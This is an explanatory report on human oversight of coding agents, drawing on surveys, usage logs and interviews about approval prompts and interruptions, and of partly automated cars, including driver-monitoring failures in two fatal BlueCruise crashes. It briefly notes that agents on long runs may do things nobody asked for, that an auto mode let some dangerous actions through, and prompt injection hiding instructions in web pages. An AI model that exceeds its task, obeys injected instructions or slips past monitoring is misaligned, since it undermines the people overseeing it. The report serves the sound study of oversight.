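Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to let through destructive commands, changes to live systems, or access to secrets and personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful developers may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions.

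Developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. Average differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and average differences between activities for only 2.1%. For example, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% did so in planning, but some gave almost none in testing and others gave full autonomy in planning. The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error and differences in how each person treats particular activities. An individual may therefore supervise security work much more closely than documentation, even though developers as a group do not agree on which activities need the most supervision.

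Respondents who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and Wu and colleagues found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricting an agent's access. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done, so many would have no record to consult if they later suspected they had wrongly approved an action.

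### Why awareness of incidents went with less scrutiny

Almost three-quarters of the developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving coding agents. Of those developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the developers who knew of none.

Heavier use could explain this, since people who work with agents constantly may hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, and for how the survey had recruited them. After this adjustment, developers who knew of incidents had 2.76 times the odds of often approving without close review (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The unadjusted odds ratio was 3.02, so the measured differences in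 use explain only a small part of the result.

The adjustment does not fully rule out heavier use as an explanation. Half the respondents used agents daily, but one daily user might face five prompts and another hundreds. The survey did not measure the number of prompts, which matters most for habituation.

Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop essential operations, reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. If they also hear about more incidents, part of the link might be due to the type of work, which the adjustment did not include.

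Careless approvals could also be the cause, leading to incidents that developers then remember. Or developers who know the risks may rely less on approval prompts because they watch the agent and interrupt it instead. More than half of all respondents said they watched and stepped in when needed, but the survey did not test whether this replaced careful approval.

Some of the link could come from how people fill in surveys. Someone who tends to agree with statements or tick many boxes would appear both well informed and careless. The result held when Wu and colleagues left out 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven action types, but that check would miss milder forms of the habit.

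The survey gives employers a reason not to assume that staff who know the risks are checking their agents' actions, though it does not show that learning about an incident makes developers less careful.

### Less work, but demanding supervision

In the survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents reduced their mental effort. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand. Developers most often found it demanding to understand code they had not written, keep track of changes, and deal with uncertainty about whether the work was correct and complete.

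Half the respondents sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among those who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding, but the correlation was weak (0.22) and does not show which came first.

Approval prompts also don't catch many of the problems that lead developers to step in, because each request can look reasonable on its own. About 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Similarly, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

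Of the 175 answers about what would earn agents more autonomy, 66% mentioned reliability. Developers also wanted to see what the agent was doing and why (35%), to limit what it could do (34%), and to undo its mistakes (19%). One wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".

### What makes an approval informative

An approval is informative to the extent that the user would have refused a harmful action. Suppose 1% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful. If a user approves everything, 1% of the approved actions are harmful. A user who approves 94% of harmless actions and 40% of harmful ones, like the first group in Yan's experiment, reduces that share to about 0.4%. To reduce it further, the user needs information that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones.

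For file edits, a diff provides much of this information. For commands, the closest equivalent is a statement of the effect, such as "deletes 4,000 records from the live customer database". Wu and colleagues recommend previewing which files or resources an action will touch, and Salerno and colleagues would also show whether the user can reverse the action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends putting the software's own warning above the model's explanation and displaying hidden characters as visible codes. It also suggests allowing one-tap approval only for actions the software has not flagged as risky.

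There is little evidence yet on how much these changes improve decisions. The clearer display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did not make people meaningfully more accurate, and Wu and colleagues list the benefit of previews as a hypothesis to test. Some of a program's effects are hard to predict because they can depend on files it reads and servers it contacts only once it is running.

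An alternative is to run the command but hold back its effects until the user has reviewed them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from the user.

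Because holding back file changes cannot reverse a leak, the system still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

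## Supervising a coding agent without approving each step

A developer who turns off permission prompts can still watch the agent work, interrupt it, answer its questions and review the result. Usage records show people moving towards this style of supervision as they gain experience, but it is harder to tell how closely they watch the agent.

### From approval to interruption

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. Logs from Claude Code let the researchers follow whole sessions. They also sampled 998,481 single actions from the company's API, the service through which other companies build Anthropic's models into their products, but could not link these actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so one of Anthropic's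 Claude models classified them.

Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

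The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns left little time for supervision. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled or people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

In the API data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may also take on more of the complex work. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because the model sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not. However, some customers may review the work in their own systems,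 where Anthropic cannot see it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, using almost 18,000 sessions from 589 open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. These developers are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* measures whole Claude Code sessions instead of turns, and reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

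Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around 10 actions per prompt on average.

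New users now start with a different default from those in the February study. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode instead of Manual mode, according to Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. A beginner may therefore see few permission prompts without having chosen to turn them off. Even before the change, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether, according to an Anthropic figure cited in a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*.

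### What experienced developers said they did

Usage logs record what people typed, but not what they read or why they trusted it. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers about this in July and August 2025. All but one used agents at least several times a week for professional work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and only four listed Claude Code among their tools.

All the developers wanted to set limits on their agents in advance, but they put very different amounts of work into it. One spent a lot of time on configuration, while another had barely changed the default settings. They mostly steered agents through the prompt for each task, though some of the more experienced developers thought standing instruction files improved the quality of the work more than these prompts did.

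They also put effort into joint planning and splitting up tasks, but found it hard to judge how much detail to give. A vague plan left the agent to guess at requirements such as security or speed, but a very detailed one could take more work than the agent saved.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too small to need it. On production software, one participant's agents typically finished within "a few dozen seconds to a minute". Runs of 20 to 25 minutes happened mainly on prototypes. The developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. One had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so another participant preferred to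 stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Most of their checking came after the agent had finished. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo. Reading code they had not written was slow, and every correction meant reading it again in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

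- **Checking the plan instead of the work.** This catches a bad plan, but it misses an agent that departs from a good one.
- **Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct.** Several participants pointed out that this is only as good as the tests.
- **Skimming.** They glanced over file names, function names and the agent's summary of its changes. One asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. Skimming is quick but lowers the catch rate, and a summary or diagram by the same agent may repeat its misunderstanding.
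- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the riskiest of these habits, because developers check less carefully where they are least able to spot a mistake. One participant gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers matched. This check helps only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

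Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Interviews cannot measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### Whether more interruptions mean closer watching

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that people are actively monitoring their agents and have learned when to step in. More than half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched their agents' output, but the experienced developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they rarely did.

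The accounts conflict less than they appear to. Even experienced Claude Code users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and someone can notice that a run is taking too long without reading any of it. The interruption rate could also rise for several reasons even if nobody watched more closely.

One is the loss of the prompts themselves. A user who sees a prompt can correct the agent by refusing the action and typing a reason. Without prompts, the same correction has to come as an interruption or wait until the turn ends. Anthropic acknowledges this, and a rough calculation shows how much it could explain. Suppose that people always interrupt a share *a* of turns in auto-approved sessions and a share *m* in the others. With 20% of sessions auto-approved among new users and 40% among experienced ones,

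0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

which gives *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. The switch to auto-approve could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted 21 times as often without prompts. That seems too large a difference, so something else probably contributed. The calculation assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. It also ignores users who keep prompts on but have saved rules that let most commands through.

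Long-standing users could also interrupt more often because their turns are longer, giving them more to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, prompts from users who showed expertise in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. If long-standing and new users differ by the same amount, the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% per turn but falls from 1% to 0.75% per action. This is only an illustration, since expertise in a task is different from long experience with the tool.

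People with many sessions may also have been different from the start. The February figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may always have preferred to let the agent run and interrupt it when they wanted something. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from these differences.

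A Claude model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. In 14%, the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt about 3% of turns to supply missing context or a correction.

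Most objections seem to come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. This fits the interviews, in which developers hand over a small task, let the agent finish and then check the result. The 46% is approximate because a model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was an objection matched human ones in only 79 of 100 test cases. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, however.

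Many interruptions also happen before the agent has changed anything. In *SWE-chat*, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent finished its plan, although that step made up only 0.1% of all actions. These users were rejecting a plan, which takes much less vigilance than spotting a bad command as it scrolls past.

The share of errors that users catch depends on how many errors there were, so even a perfect count of corrections isn't enough to calculate it. Users who stopped 3% of turns would have caught three-quarters of the problems if 4% of turns needed stopping, but only about one in seven if 20% did.

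There is better evidence that knowing the task helps people recover from problems. Anthropic compared sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value. Experts went on to succeed, with firm evidence such as passing tests or saved work, in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The model judged both expertise and success from the same conversations, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

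### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also hand control back on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. A model classified why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude Code also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to ask for a password or other access (12%), and to get approval before acting (11%).

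Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it has some ability to recognise when it is unsure, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as a separate planning mode could also explain some of the difference.

The two sets of usage data differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with agents asking questions in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 4.5%. Their example of an agent question uses a tool that shows the user a menu of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text at the end of a reply.

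An agent can ask too often, because a question can break the developer's concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. A question is worth asking only if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 30 minutes. If the question would make the developer lose 12 minutes of concentration, the agent should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong is above 40%. If the developer is already waiting and can answer in one minute, it should ask when the chance is above about 3%.

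The timing of a question can therefore matter as much as its content. An agent could save small questions for the end of a turn, or ask them before the developer moves on to something else. Keeping the agent silent does not necessarily protect the developer's attention, because the developer may still break off every few minutes to check on it. The same paper cites a study of 4,910 tasks in which developers' own decisions to switch away could be more disruptive than outside interruptions.

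Another way to reduce demands on people's attention is to filter the agents' questions. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents rewrote six programs in a different programming language and raised 125 issues. An automatic filter resolved 96 of them and passed 29 to the user, who spent about five minutes on each. At that pace, handling all 125 would have taken more than 10 hours instead of about two and a half. Most of the 29 were requests to clarify the task or the way of working, such as whether passing only some of the tests was good enough. The filter saves the user time only if it gives the answers the user would have given.

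### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to check in

Because developers want very different amounts of oversight, *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that tries to learn each user's preferences from their decisions. In an initial survey of 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get past review.

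Hedwig first applies any fixed rules, such as a ban on changing files in a certain folder, which the software enforces as technical blocks. For other actions, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

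Here *z* is a weighted sum of the features. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig silently allows actions that score above 0.90. It also allows those between 0.20 and 0.90, but marks them for the user to look at afterwards. Below 0.20, it stops and asks the user.

Hedwig adjusts the weights after each user decision. In the standard version of this method, the size of the adjustment depends on how far the score was from the decision, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Refusing an action that scored 0.9 therefore changes the weights nine times as much as approving it would. Users can also withdraw trust directly, for example by telling Hedwig to ask again about all changes to one part of the project.

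Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions for each, repeated three times, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. Both agents then did two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. Another model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to see first. The counts leave out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

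| Developer | Agent | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | None needed | 0 |

The two check-ins that Claude Code missed were for changes to how other code calls a function, which its instructions had told it to raise. Shukla and colleagues argue that Hedwig's errors are preferable, because a needless check-in takes the developer about two seconds. That holds for a developer who is already watching, but research on interruptions suggests that one absorbed in other work would lose many minutes.

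The test had no real users and ran each task only once, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not that it would help developers. Hedwig also had 60 rounds of training, while Claude Code had only its instructions.

Because Hedwig learns from approvals, it may treat unread approvals as a sign of trust and ask for approval less often. It tracks how carefully the user reviews changes, which could limit this problem. It does not yet consider whether a change is reversible, so two actions with the same features could get the same score even if one would be much harder to undo.

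### Whether agents could safely have more latitude

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily between model releases instead of jumping whenever a better model came out. This suggests that users were slowly making use of abilities the models already had.

Anthropic also compares the length of turns with METR's measurements. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turns was about 42 minutes. But METR's figure measures the difficulty of tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent working at seven times human speed would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so there may be no gap between the two measurements. Turns may also be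 short only because people ask for many small things. And a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its results.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive because they include success rates. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But if the agent improved over those months, people may have stepped in less because it needed less help, and the drop would not show that they had been supervising too closely before. The success rate also relies on a Claude model's judgment of which tasks succeeded.

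An agent may also be able to finish a task without being safe to leave alone with it. In the API data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which supports giving agents wide latitude over the rest. But at the same rate, Claude Code sessions with four turns of 10 actions each would average about one irreversible action every three sessions.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that coding agents' autonomy is growing faster than people's oversight of them. In 41% of their sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. The share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. Code written almost entirely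 by agents also cost more, with a median of $2.71 per 100 lines kept, compared with $0.92 for code written jointly.

These comparisons do not show that closer supervision would have prevented the weaknesses. Developers may leave different kinds of projects to agents, and two of the scanner's rules produced almost half of the warnings. Users objected to the agent's work about as often when it wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote some themselves, so they had not stopped supervising. They may have been judging whether the program worked, which would not reveal most security weaknesses.

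The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agrees with Anthropic that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe, but objects that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. An agent's record on ordinary work is weak evidence about this danger, because the attacker chooses the situation where it will fail.

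Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, but to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, though research on approval fatigue also supports it. However, some actions finish too quickly for even an attentive developer to stop. A command that wipes a database, for example, can take less than a second.

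## Drivers who supervise partial automation

A driver using partial automation gets no permission prompt before the car acts, so catching a mistake in time depends on watching the road.

### Why a rare failure leaves so little time

The automation may give no sign that it has failed. In both BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated, the car kept to its lane at a steady speed until impact. The drivers could have noticed the problem only by looking ahead and realising that the vehicle in front was stationary.

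Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* approaches a stationary vehicle. The driver takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*. The car covers a distance of *vt* before the brakes come on and *v*²/(2*a*) while it stops. Dividing the total by *v* gives the warning time the driver needs, measured in seconds of travel at the original speed:

*t* + *v*/(2*a*)

A driver who takes two seconds to react and brakes hard on a dry road (7 metres per second squared) needs 3.4 seconds at 45 mph and 4.3 seconds at 71 mph.

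In the second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, the stopped cars came into view about 160 metres ahead, five seconds away at the Ford's speed of about 71 mph. Even an attentive driver would have had less than a second to spare, and another car may have blocked the view for part of that time. At the posted limit of 45 mph, the driver would have had 7.9 seconds, with more than four to spare.

Looking away uses up some of this time and slows the reaction that follows. The NTSB cites a simulator study of ordinary driving in which a hazard appeared just after the driver looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers reacted in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they reacted in two seconds on average and crashed more often.

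Hazards are also harder to spot when they are rare. In one experiment cited by the NTSB, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and people could detect most of the hazards from less than half a second of video. In another, 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards. Drivers using partial automation face this problem as well as the complacency that laboratory studies have found in people monitoring reliable systems.

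### Four weeks with a partly automated Volvo

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have filmed drivers to see how their behavior changes as they get used to partial automation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 people from the Boston area who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to keep at least one hand on the wheel.

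The drivers used Pilot Assist whenever they liked. Analysts reviewed video from motorways and similar roads and noted when drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something distracting, such as using a phone, operating the car's screen, eating or grooming. The study's 2024 preprint, *Rinse and repeat*, gives the detailed results. An odds ratio above 1 means drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist than driving manually.

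| Group | Weeks | Time distracted, manual | Time distracted, Pilot Assist | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17 to 1.51) |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.76) |
| B | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26 to 1.70) |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03 to 5.45) |
| C | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10 to 4.58) |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59) |

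The odds ratios account for repeated observations of the same person, so they differ from a direct comparison of the percentages. Of the six, only group B's in the second fortnight and group C's in the first clearly differ from 1.

In groups A and B, distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled from the first two weeks to the second. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

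Group A also began to let go of the wheel. Its odds of driving with both hands off were 3.8 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it in the first fortnight, and 17 times as high in the second (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 88). But these drivers had both hands off for only 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight. Group C's odds were 11 times as high with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and eight times as high in the second. Group B almost never let go.

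Following the same people over time avoids a weakness of the Claude Code usage records, in which new and experienced users may be different kinds of people. However, groups A and B used Pilot Assist very little in the second fortnight. Group B's 24.7% comes from only 0.6 hours of driving, so it amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among 10 people. Group C's figures are more reliable because they come from almost 26 hours of Pilot Assist use over the four weeks.

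It is unclear from the study why group C behaved differently, because the groups differed in several ways. Group A drove before two software updates, group B between them and group C after both. The first update kept the automatic steering working on more stretches of road, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Group C's training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits. Group C also drove at least twice as many hours on these roads. Reagan and colleagues suggest that group C may have relaxed sooner because they drove a lot in conditions where the system works well.

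### How a car monitors its driver

No car can measure attention directly, so carmakers use the driver's hands or eyes as a substitute. Driver monitoring typically works in these steps:

1. Sensors collect evidence. A torque sensor detects small turning forces on the steering wheel, which suggest that someone is holding it. A camera aimed at the driver's face estimates where the driver is looking. BlueCruise sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwells, and counts only the windscreen as attentive.
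2. A timer runs while the evidence of attention is missing. In the 2022 Fords, the first alert comes after the driver has looked away for five seconds. When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, a separate warning comes after 15 seconds without any steering force.
3. The car gives a mild alert, such as a message and a chime. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that carmakers often start gently to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving.
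4. If the driver does not respond, the alerts become more insistent. BlueCruise adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel.
5. As a last resort, the car slows down. BlueCruise brakes to about 6 mph if it can see the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lines.
6. Some cars then lock the driver out of the automation, often for the rest of the trip.

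At 71 mph, a car travels about 159 metres in five seconds, almost exactly the distance at which the stopped cars in Philadelphia came into view. A driver who looked away as they came into view would have received the first alert five seconds later, at about the moment of impact.

### What new Tesla drivers learned from the alerts

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot used steering force to judge whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, and did not monitor them with the car's interior camera. Drivers could also respond to a reminder to hold the wheel by using the controls on it.

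The drivers received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. A reminder began with a small icon, a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, usually within 15 seconds, the car added one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone as it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers responded to 98% of the reminders at the first, silent stage. Another 72 escalated to tones, and 16 of those ended with the car disabling Autopilot.

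| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers set off more reminders as the month went on but let fewer of them escalate. First-stage reminders shortened from 3.5 seconds on average in the first week to 3.1 in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond faster, but drivers with both hands off the wheel still took about 2.8 seconds to put one back. They also let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

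Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. The share of time they looked away from both the road and the screen rose by nine points, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could do something else before the alerts became unpleasant. These figures cover only the time around reminders, so they do not measure how much distraction increased over whole trips.

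Many reminders were probably false alarms. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage cases where the video was clear enough to tell. A resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

The fall in lockouts suggests that losing Autopilot for the rest of the trip discourages long periods of inattention. But most of the evidence comes from one driver, who had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, perhaps because they had not noticed or understood the message.

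### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB's investigation shows that a camera that tracks the driver's gaze can miss inattention. On 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through San Antonio at night, following directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane on a straight, lit stretch of motorway. At 75 mph, he had about 12 seconds to see it, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

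The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it. The record of the last five seconds shows him looking back and forth:

- central screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- central screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- central screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds.

Each glance at the road reset the five-second timer, so the driver got no further alert. The software recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The car hit the Honda without braking and killed the other driver.

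The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, a car must warn drivers who look away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. A car that met this standard would probably have warned him again. But he had looked away after each of the two alerts he received in the last 30 seconds, so another might not have saved the Honda's driver.

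The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. A woman using BlueCruise at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit the car of a driver who had stopped to help a motorist whose car had broken down. The driver who had stopped and the motorist both died.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the Ford alerted its driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen, but a still image showed her holding what looked like a phone. Investigators recreated the scene and found that the software could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

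The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes that a driver is impaired. Ford had designed the monitoring system to detect distraction but not drowsiness or impairment.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver's heavy drinking. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by the phone. It attributed that distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Speeding contributed too, as did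 a design that let drivers use BlueCruise without the feature that adjusts their speed to the posted limit.

The evidence of overreliance is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was sober and, in the NTSB's view, understood the system's limits. He told Ford that he was paying attention, but his recorded gaze was inconsistent with that. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit, and might well have crashed a car without partial automation. The two cases are examples of how monitoring can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

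In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) called for national standards for these systems. The NTSB can only recommend changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes US vehicle safety rules. In its full report, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and alerts drivers early enough to limit the time they spend looking away. It recommends the same changes to Ford, and also asks the company to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to lower the amount by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit, currently up to 20 mph. The NTSB again asks NHTSA to require technology in all new cars that detects drunk drivers and can stop or limit the car.

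Ford told the investigators that it weighs the risk of braking for no reason much as the rest of the industry does. That may explain why the cars did not brake, but it does not address the gaps in driver monitoring.

### Tesla's supervised systems in 2026

Tesla has two systems that need supervision. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, while Full Self-Driving can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. A driver using Full Self-Driving therefore has to check more kinds of maneuver, such as whether the car is stopping for a red light.

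Tesla says both systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). But many Tesla drivers say the systems let them take their hands off for long periods. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to improve how Autopilot makes sure drivers are paying attention.

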